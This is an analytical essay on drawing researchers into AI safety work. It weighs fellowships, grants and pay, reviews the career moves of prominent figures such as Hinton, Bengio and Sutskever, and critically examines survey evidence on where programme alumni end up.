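People who can leave their current work for a few months have more choices. Levine recommends ARENA's curriculum for learning the engineering side of safety research. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long theory course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. SPAR and MATS pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project, and SPAR does so remotely.

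The 2026 summer programme at MATS lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or online. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power, as well as housing, meals and travel. Fellows had a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, and a research manager who helped keep the project on course. About three-quarters of fellows typically continue in a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS has supported 446 fellows in four years, and by its own count about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security.

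MATS deals with most of a beginner's difficulties. A doctoral student can spend a summer there, perhaps write a paper, and return to university if the work does not suit them. The program works less well for senior engineers, who might have to resign from their jobs to take part and may dislike being trainees again among much younger people.

MATS accepts people from many backgrounds, and established researchers can apply, but they may be more useful in other roles. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety has many early-career researchers and few experienced managers, so some organisations ask senior researchers to manage even when this is not what they do best. A capability researcher who has led a large team could take over that work while learning about safety.

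### Grants for people and projects

Personal transition grants cover living costs while someone retrains or tries independent research. The Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving have both made such grants. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn used one from the Long-Term Future Fund to do safety research alongside his doctorate. He then paused the doctorate, joined MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Another recipient, who now works at Coefficient Giving, thought a career development grant had mainly sped up a move they would probably have made anyway.

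A grant for retraining does not cover the risk of having no job afterwards. In March 2026, a participant in an online debate about field-building suggested insuring people against this. Someone who tried to start a field-building project, failed and could not find another decent job would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. This could cost up to $300,000 a person, but the participant expected most people to find work within a few months, at a cost of $15,000 or less each. The same guarantee could work for researchers, though it would matter less to a successful capability researcher, whose old employer or a competitor would probably hire them again.

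Project grants let researchers work on safety without leaving their jobs. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. University labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship. OpenAI said applicants needed no experience in alignment. It disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024.

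AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign among the recipients.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, started a larger fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with about £15 million. That was more than the field's largest philanthropic funder had recently spent in a year on technical alignment and oversight. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put that spending at around $12 million. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that supported the fund.

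UK AISI's call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, invited applications from fields whose researchers "may never have considered this topic before". The institute also published research problems in areas it thought the safety community underrated. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning among the priorities, so the researcher with the cleaning robot could have applied. UK AISI's *How to apply* gave newcomers only six weeks between the launch and the deadline.

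UK AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The funded projects were in eight countries, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

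Many of the recipients were well established. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could influence AI systems, including systems designed to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three more professors, Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit Yoshua Bengio had founded to build safer AI, so it supported his move into safety work after he had already made it.

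These awards are good evidence that senior academics will work on alignment when someone pays for the research. They are weaker evidence that academics will switch to safety work, since a professor can run one alignment project alongside five others. Some recipients might also have found funding for the same work elsewhere.

UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but applications remain closed. It now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty matters to professors because a doctoral student needs several years of support. A professor who moved a whole research group into alignment after winning one grant would soon have to find another funder.

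Companies also offer computing power, which academics often lack. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). It suggested, for example, training models to get better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them.

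| Offer | Amount | Who can use it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, summer 2026 | $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing | Students and others free for 12 weeks |
| OpenAI Superalignment fellowship, announced 2023 | $150,000 for one year | Graduate students |
| OpenAI Superalignment grants, announced 2023 | $100,000 to $2 million | University labs, nonprofits and independent researchers |
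| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers with a team or an institution |
| Thinking Machines grants, 2026 | Up to $50,000 in training credits | Researchers who already have an income |

### Pay and prestige

None of this money comes close to the highest pay at frontier AI companies. MATS's stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing and meals. Someone who earns $1 million a year would give up about $231,000 over the 12 weeks of the program, or 15 times the stipend. At £1 million a person, the Alignment Project's entire £27 million would pay 27 people for one year.

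80,000 Hours accepts that the safety field cannot match AI companies' pay and concludes that it must compete with arguments and ideas. Some people do accept less. UK AISI employs over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it can offer them early access to leading models and influence over government policy. A researcher with substantial savings may value these more than another year's salary. Others can avoid most of the pay cut by joining a safety team at a frontier AI company.

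Prestige costs less to provide than higher salaries. A conference paper or a grant to a well-known professor shows younger colleagues that they can work on safety and still have a respectable career. This helps most in universities, where researchers depend on their peers for jobs and publications. Staff at frontier AI companies may care more about working on the newest models, which a small outside grant cannot give them access to.

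### Hiring engineers by contract

Funders can also pay for engineering skill without persuading anyone to change careers. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) studied whether IT consultancies could supply people for safety projects. It identified 403 firms offering machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million employees, and used keywords and language models to assess employees' online résumés. Its central estimate was that 1,121 of these employees could do technical machine-learning research (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165).

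The true number could easily lie outside this wide range. In tests, the method wrongly accepted about 7% of unsuitable people. Among 3.3 million employees, that would mean more than 240,000 false matches. Schons and colleagues corrected for this with assumptions about how rare research talent is in consultancies, and the result depends heavily on those assumptions. When they applied the same method to Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees, they found only nine machine-learning researchers.

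A practical test gave clearer results. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, including 57 from outside their list, and gave eight of them a three-day task in July and August 2025. Each had to extend a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a language model and add it to an existing testing system. Three scored above 90%, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. Their prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour.

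Some consultancies can therefore do difficult engineering for safety projects. But even the best ones wanted an outside expert, such as a senior alignment researcher, to choose the goals and take responsibility for the research direction. Hiring a consultancy would help an experienced safety researcher get more done, but would not reduce the shortage of such researchers.

Schons and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The agents scored between 30% and 40%, and all 16 attempts failed. That result is now badly out of date. Levine reports that by May 2026, the best AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The length of task that the best systems could complete about half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. Even if it doubled only every seven months,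 it would have reached 24 hours, or three working days, by about September 2026.

### Whether retraining pays off in time

If AI systems can soon do the work that newcomers are learning to do, retraining may not be worthwhile. In March 2026, after a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving published an essay calling field-building underrated, one commenter guessed that half the people who started serious work on AI safety in the following year would always be worse at research than the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and would already have put less effort into reaching complete beginners.

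The grantmaker replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. Very short timelines would mainly weaken the case for teaching people in high school. Another participant thought talented newcomers would use AI systems to learn faster and fill gaps in their knowledge, so they would not need five years of research experience.

How quickly a recruit becomes useful matters more the sooner AI takes over most safety research. If that happens in *T* years and a recruit needs *r* years to become useful, the recruit has *T* − *r* years to contribute. Suppose a student needs two years and an experienced machine-learning researcher needs six months. With ten years left, the researcher has 9.5 useful years and the student has 8, a difference of less than 20%. With three years left, the researcher has 2.5 useful years and the student has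 only one. If the student could instead become useful in one year, as the grantmaker's experience suggests is possible, the researcher's advantage in the three-year case would fall to 25%.

Short timelines strengthen the case for recruiting established researchers. The logarithmic model often made them worth only slightly more than equally able students, but it did not include how long each would take to train.

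Another participant objected that research accounts for very little of what people in AI safety achieve. This person thought they have most of their influence by helping others understand the situation and find ways to reduce the risk, and that much of this work is not technical. The first commenter agreed that automation was a weaker argument against recruiting for policy and communications, but thought newcomers who could not contribute to research would find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators. Others expected much more money for safety work soon, partly from Anthropic staff who plan to give away their wealth, and thought the field should now train people who could use it.

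Researchers can already leave much of the reading and drafting to AI systems. For the invitation to mathematicians, Levine had a model summarise about 100 safety papers and use the summaries to draft each section. Levine chose the structure, edited the drafts heavily and set the tests that a suggested problem had to pass.

Experiments with a clear measure of success, including many that Amodei and colleagues proposed, are probably among the next tasks that researchers will hand over to AI agents. The cleaning robot is an easy starting point for a newcomer because the researcher can count the remaining messes, but an AI agent can use the same count to test hundreds of remedies. A newcomer who learns only to run such experiments may find that the skill loses its value within a year or two.

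One participant in the March debate expected newcomers to spend their time managing groups of AI agents, and thought another agent could soon do that job too unless the person knew enough about AI safety. Similarly, the consultancies could do the engineering but wanted someone else to choose the goals.

For now, the people most worth recruiting are probably those who can judge which research is useful. Established researchers have had more practice at this than students, but that practice was in capability research, so they may misjudge which safety problems matter.

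## Prominent researchers who changed direction

Some of the best-known people in AI have changed direction without a fellowship or a retraining grant. Because they explained their reasons in public, we can learn more about established researchers from their careers than from the evidence on students. But famous researchers can change subject more easily than most of their colleagues, because they have money, tenure or a reputation that carries over to new work.

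### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, including long periods when few colleagues thought they would work. In 2012, he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an image-recognition system that led much of the field to train larger networks on more powerful chips. Hinton then worked part-time at Google for ten years and left in May 2023, aged 75.

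Hinton said he left Google so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". He had also become concerned about his own part in advancing AI, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He wanted scientists to make sure they could control AI before expanding it further, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

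Since then, Hinton has given many lectures and interviews about the risks, and his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics brought him a larger audience. He did not start a research programme on alignment.

Yoshua Bengio, who turned from capability research to safety, has described his change of mind in unusual detail. His research on "attention", a method that lets a neural network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, led to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he had hardly thought about harmful uses of his work because the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening.

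Bengio already knew the argument about existential risk. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood why an AI system might pursue something its developers did not intend. He was glad that some people studied the problem, but he expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away and probably very different from current systems, so he found it hard to see how anyone could design safety measures for it yet. He kept trying to give neural networks the capacity for slow, deliberate reasoning.

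When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its errors. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, data and training. Bengio had also spent over two years on a method that might supply the kind of reasoning language models still lacked. If he was close to succeeding, he thought, human-level AI could not be very far off. He now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

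He also came to think that human-level systems would quickly become superhuman, a point he said Hinton had explained well in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023. Computers can copy what they have learned to one another much faster than people can share it by talking, which transmits about 39 bits per second. A network link that carries ten billion bits per second can move as much in one second as a person could say in eight years of nonstop talking.

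Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He then read more safety research and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. According to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. That November, the British government commissioned him to lead an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* compares the report with the work of the UN's climate panel.

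Bengio later returned to technical research with the aim of making AI safer. In April 2025 he gave a TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, about what he considered a safer way to develop AI, and in June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI". This system would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. It could check an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

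### Two founders of OpenAI

Sutskever moved from Hinton's laboratory to Google and then helped found OpenAI, where he was chief scientist while the company developed its GPT models. In 2023 he and Jan Leike, an experienced alignment researcher, began co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team.

That November, Sutskever helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever lost his seat on the board and left the company in May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. He wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and he made no complaint about safety.

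A month later, Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, without pressure to sell anything sooner. They intended to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. SSI has raised more than $7 billion. In July 2026, Nvidia invested in it and agreed to supply enough chips to increase its computing power about tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI still had not released any notable models or research papers. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

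John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, had been interested in safety for much longer than his job titles suggest. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. He also led the later stages of training for the model behind ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*.

In August 2024, Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, alongside people who cared about the same questions. He said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that his decision was personal. Five months later, he left Anthropic for a start-up run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, could not find out why. Schulman wrote that he had enjoyed the research environment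 at Anthropic but had found another opportunity "extremely compelling" (Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic* reprints the message).

The start-up was Thinking Machines, which now offers computing credits for safety research. Schulman became its chief scientist. In September 2026 he discussed how close AI is to improving itself in Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which featured researchers from what Patel called the "openish companies". He is clearly still interested in the subject, but Thinking Machines mainly helps customers train models, and outsiders cannot tell how much of his time goes to safety.

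### A dinner and a resignation

None of these four men is known to have changed direction because an advocate approached him. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, says a conversation did influence him. Over dinner in 2025, Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, showed him a photograph of his own two young sons and asked how people could build AI so that children like them would grow up safely. According to The Decoder, the meeting affected Babuschkin deeply. He left xAI that August to start Babuschkin Ventures, which planned to fund safety research and companies working on AI that benefits people.

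Babuschkin already cared about the danger before the dinner. In his farewell post, which SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted, he recalled that Musk had warned about powerful AI for years. The two men agreed that AI should benefit humanity, then recruited engineers and built xAI. The same concern that led Babuschkin to build AI later led him to fund safety work. The timing also allows another explanation, since xAI's chatbot had produced Nazi rhetoric a month before he left, although he had only praise for the company.

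The most widely noticed departure of 2026, and a much angrier one, was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, and that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he urged researchers at other AI companies to consider demanding different conditions.

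Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before he would have received it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he may have lost a great deal of money. This makes his explanation more believable than most, because people who only want attention can usually get it while giving up less money.

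### What moved them

Progress in AI had the clearest effect on Hinton and Bengio. In 2019, Bengio encountered the argument about loss of control in a book by one of the field's most respected scientists, but it did not change his plans. Four years later, he accepted much the same argument after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. Gates's interviews similarly suggested that interest in alignment depended more on expecting AGI than on accepting the argument for alignment.

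Russell's draft may still have mattered, because when Bengio's forecast changed, he already knew why a very capable system might be dangerous. The book would have seemed a failure to anyone who judged it by what Bengio did in the following three years. Gates's six-month follow-up and Arkose's six-month form would both have been too early to record his transition.

But thousands of other researchers saw ChatGPT and continued their existing work. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, continued to dismiss the danger. Bengio attributes such differences to psychology, because accepting the risk can mean accepting that your life's work may do great harm, and most people want to believe they are useful to society. He had understood Russell's case intellectually but avoided thinking about what it meant for him.

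This is plausible as an account of Bengio's own experience. It is harder to test as an explanation of why other people disagree, because an advocate could use it to dismiss any objection. Bengio avoids this by asking people on both sides, including himself, to examine their motives. A researcher who has spent years warning about AI also has a reputation to protect.

Bengio and Babuschkin both mention children. Bengio wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandson, and later told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable. Tegmark's photograph seems to have worked, although readers in Gates's pilot study had complained about texts that emphasised fear. But a dinner between two prominent people who already agree on a lot is very different from an email to a stranger, and nobody reports the dinners that fail to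 persuade the guest.

It is harder to tell whether colleagues influenced these researchers. In his 2023 essay, Bengio thanked Sören Mindermann and David Krueger, who both work on AI safety, so he was in touch with people in the field by then. He did not say whether they had helped to change his mind or had only commented on a draft. Schulman joined Anthropic a few months after Leike, his former colleague, but neither has said publicly that Leike recruited him.

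Disputes with an employer seem to have affected where people worked more than what they worked on. Leike, the clearest example, left OpenAI after disagreements with its leaders and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*. He then continued his alignment research at Anthropic. Sutskever was already leading a safety team when he tried to remove Altman. Hinton and Schulman both denied that they had left in protest, though departing employees have reasons to avoid criticizing their employers. Only Coxon said he gave up capability research because of a complaint about his employers.

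### Why the moves are hard to count

Coxon stopped doing capability research, but a full transition would also mean taking up safety work. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Nolan and Huamani (2026) did not report what he would do next. Whether leaving a company reduces the danger from AI is a separate question.

Schulman's case shows how much a count of researchers who moved into safety can depend on its date. A survey of OpenAI's former staff in the autumn of 2024 would have accurately recorded him as a capability researcher who had moved into alignment, an apparent success for the safety field. By the following spring, he had left his alignment job for a start-up with no announced product.

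SSI is difficult for a different reason. Its name gives equal weight to safety and capability, and building a safe superintelligence requires building a superintelligence. When Sutskever announced the deal with Nvidia, he said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". He might have meant a training method that keeps systems under control as they grow, a cheaper way to make them intelligent, or a method that does both.

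Outsiders could judge SSI better if they knew how it divides its staff and computing power, and whether it has ever delayed a more capable system because a safety test failed. SSI has published nothing that would settle either point. It has no products to sell, which gives it one less reason to hurry, but investors who have put in billions of dollars presumably expect something in return. For now, Sutskever's clearest period of safety research is his time on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

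LawZero also has to build a capable system, because a Scientist AI that predicted badly could not recognise dangerous actions. But Bengio has described the system's purpose and why it should be safer than an agent, so other researchers can check whether the work matches that purpose.

An employer's reputation is a poor guide to what a new recruit does there. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies, but Karpathy joined the team that runs the large-scale initial training of its Claude models. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) describes this training as the source of Claude's core knowledge and capabilities. Counting every move to Anthropic as a move into safety would therefore misclassify his.

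The six main cases can therefore produce very different totals.

| Researcher | Lasting move into safety research | Lasting move into any safety work, including advocacy and funding | Any change of work with safety as a stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sutskever | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Schulman | No, as far as outsiders can tell | No, as far as outsiders can tell | Yes |
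| Babuschkin | No | Probably | Yes |
| Coxon | None reported | None reported | Yes |

Only Bengio clearly meets the strictest test, and all six meet the loosest. A field-building organisation that wanted its results to look good could report only the last column without saying anything false.

### Whether other researchers followed

Advocates value famous recruits partly because other researchers may follow them. Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk, ahead of the heads of the leading AI companies, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Some of the other signatories may have found it easier to sign below two Turing Award winners, but others would have signed anyway.

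Hinton may also have influenced Bengio, who praised his Cambridge talk, but at most he strengthened a view that Bengio already held. Bengio had signed the letter calling for caution two months before that talk and a month before Hinton left Google.

The share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety barely changed between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and autumn 2023, so Hinton's and Bengio's warnings may not have quickly changed opinion across the profession. But many researchers were probably sympathetic before the two spoke, and the survey question would not have shown a shift from mild agreement to real alarm.

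Huamani reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the company's senior employees were more worried than its junior ones.

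Both men already worked on safety, so Coxon had not recruited them. The July letter from AI company employees, which by then had over 1,300 signatures, came two months before he resigned, so he could not have inspired it, though it may have encouraged him to speak. Nobody has published a count of capability researchers who left or changed projects because of him.

The founders may have more influence as employers than as examples. Bengio's nonprofit can hire people who want to work on safety, and Babuschkin can fund projects that would not otherwise start. Jobs do not guarantee lasting commitment, though. Daniel Gross, who co-founded SSI with Sutskever and was its first chief executive, left after about a year to join Meta's new superintelligence lab.

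These few famous cases cannot show how often capability researchers move into safety, because the rate depends on the comparison group. Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, or 67%, now warn that AI could be catastrophic. If only 1,000 people push general capabilities forward, as one advocate estimated in 2022, the six researchers in the table would be 0.6% of them. They would be about 0.004% of the 165,226 authors whom O'Donovan and colleagues found. Reporters also write about researchers who are famous or have made dramatic statements, so none of these figures counts less prominent engineers who move quietly from training models to testing them.

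## What is known about where recruits end up

Organisations that train people for AI safety know whom they have taught, so they can track their careers more systematically than someone following news about famous researchers. Several of these organisations and the field's largest funder have tried to do this. Most of the people they tracked were students or early in their careers.

Almost all of these figures suffer from response bias, because people who stayed in AI safety are more likely to answer a survey about it than people who left. The figures are also little evidence of how much difference a programme made, because someone who finished a fellowship and now works in safety might have got there without it.

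### How many stay in the field

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%).

The response rate implies about 157 alumni, 56 of whom reported doing alignment research. The true share could range from 36%, if no nonrespondents were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment research, the share would be 57%.

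The 78% also combines people in very different positions. An independent researcher might have a generous grant or be working unpaid between job applications. One alumnus had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. If only jobs and internships count, the reported share falls to 49% and the minimum to about 22%.

In the MATS survey, 1.4% of respondents, or one person, worked on capabilities. MATS had first reported 7%, or five people, but published a correction. Two of the five had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered, and another two had answered in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data. Including those two late answers would raise the figure to 4.1%, but MATS considered that misleading because MATS had excluded other late answers. With so few respondents, counting one or two more people can double or triple a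 small percentage.

MATS more recently reported that about 80% of its 446 alumni, or about 357 people, work in AI safety or security. The figure comes from a recruitment post that gives no method. In a comment on the 2024 results, MATS had said it was looking up where each former fellow worked, since this is usually public. If the 80% came from that search, it is much better evidence than the survey, because it includes alumni who would not answer a survey. But safety and security is a broader category than alignment, so the two figures do not show that more alumni now stay.

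MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, mostly from recent cohorts. *Where do MATS alumni go*, which analyses them, gives no response rate and warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to reply. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the larger analysis that contains this one, advises readers to treat the survey results as an upper limit.

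Retention figures depend as much on how safety work is defined as on who answers. MATS checked on fellows who had stayed for the extension of an earlier programme, presumably some of its most committed. About five months later, 61% worked full time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety-related work. A recruiter could accurately report the group's retention as either 61% or 83%.

Christopher Clay built a larger dataset for *Where do AI safety fellows go* by reading the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. About a third had been at MATS. Several of the other programmes train people for policy work, and one trains journalists, so the dataset covers much more than technical research.

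About 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the information and then judging case by case what counted as safety work. Clay said there was no formal definition and described the result as a rough indication. It does not independently confirm MATS's 80%, because many of the same people are in both groups.

LinkedIn data also has a form of response bias, because it includes only alumni who listed their fellowship. Clay estimated that these were a third to a half of all alumni. A reader suspected that people who had left AI safety were the most likely to omit the fellowship, because employers elsewhere would not recognise the name. Senior safety researchers may omit it too, to avoid unwanted messages. If everyone missing from the dataset had left the field, the share of alumni still in it would be 27% to 40%.

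Only 80 of the 647 people (12.4%) had done another AI safety fellowship first, and Clay concluded that the programmes mostly recruit people from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that the same few people move between programmes, although 11.1% did another fellowship afterwards. But people with no earlier fellowship may not be new to AI safety, since some may have spent years in a university safety group. People are also less likely to list small or less competitive programmes on their profiles, so the true share who had done an earlier fellowship is probably higher than 12.4%.

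### What people say influenced them

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. One open-ended question asked them to list the four most important influences on their career.

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker there, reported the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%, a series of effective altruism conferences at 12%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing at 11%. Only six people named MATS, which had started less than two years before, and five named an online course in AI safety.

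Bergal acknowledged that the sample could be unrepresentative because Coefficient had found some respondents through the organisations it wanted to evaluate. Respondents may also have thought of programmes that Coefficient funded because Coefficient was asking, and many might one day want a grant from it. Bergal added that the answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

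80,000 Hours cites the survey as evidence that field-building works. It is hard to believe that these programmes had no effect, since many respondents named one when they could have named a parent, a professor or a book. But Coefficient surveyed only people who had joined the field or were likely to. If a university group persuaded five students and failed to interest 50 others, the survey might include the five but would leave out the 50. Respondents may also have named important influences that didn't change whether they entered the field. Someone who met their closest colleagues at a conference may list it among their top four influences even if they would certainly have joined without it.

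### Who would have joined anyway

80,000 Hours has roughly estimated the counterfactual effect of BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety. BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom were working full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumed that the courses had made each of those 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, and concluded that BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

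The answer depends almost entirely on the 10%, which is an assumption and can mean two things. If 10% of the 1,000 would not have joined without BlueDot, the result is 100 careers. If the course instead raised each person's chance of joining by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, one in 11 of those who joined did so because of it, which gives about 91 careers. The difference between the two results grows as the assumed effect gets larger.

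| Assumed effect | Careers, if this share would not otherwise have joined | Careers, if each person's chance rose by this proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 91 |
| 30% | 300 | 231 |

To estimate the effect of its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot looked up all 342 people from the course and surveyed them in early 2024. By then, 123 worked roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. After comparing people's answers with the career plans in their original applications, BlueDot estimated that 20 of the 105 newcomers, or 19%, would not have been in the field without the course. It believed it had helped the other 85 find good opportunities sooner or do better work.

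This study avoids most of the response bias because BlueDot searched for every student. Of the 342 students, 18 (about 5%) were already in the field when they enrolled. If that share held for all 7,000 people BlueDot had reached, about 350 of the 1,000 alumni with safety roles had not needed recruiting. Of the remaining 650, 19% is about 124 careers, close to 80,000 Hours' figure. With the assumed 10% effect, the total would be 65. However, later courses may have attracted different people, and BlueDot's staff were evaluating their own work.

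The figure of 1,000 alumni is close to the size of the whole field, which 80,000 Hours puts at just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. If both counts used the same definition, nearly everyone in AI safety would have taken a BlueDot course. More likely, BlueDot counts some jobs that the 80,000 Hours estimate leaves out, and the field has grown since 2025.

BlueDot Impact's newer claims are harder to check. It reports in *About us* that it has trained more than 10,000 people. It also advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but does not define an impactful role.

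An assessment of another programme, AI Safety Camp, shows how much the method can matter. The camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, and its organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research to find out whether it produced new safety researchers. Arb's directors were both camp alumni, but Holton carried out the investigation independently. Only 24 people, around a tenth of all participants, answered a survey, and four of them (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research.

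The assessors then looked up 101 people from three earlier camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and had since published something beyond their camp project. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, they judged that eight of the 101 (7.9%) had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. That is less than half the survey's figure. If none of the people who didn't answer the survey had changed direction, the share would be 1.6%.

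Even a real career change may add less to the field than it seems to. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. If half of BlueDot's 100 careers were in jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have taken, the field gained 50 people.

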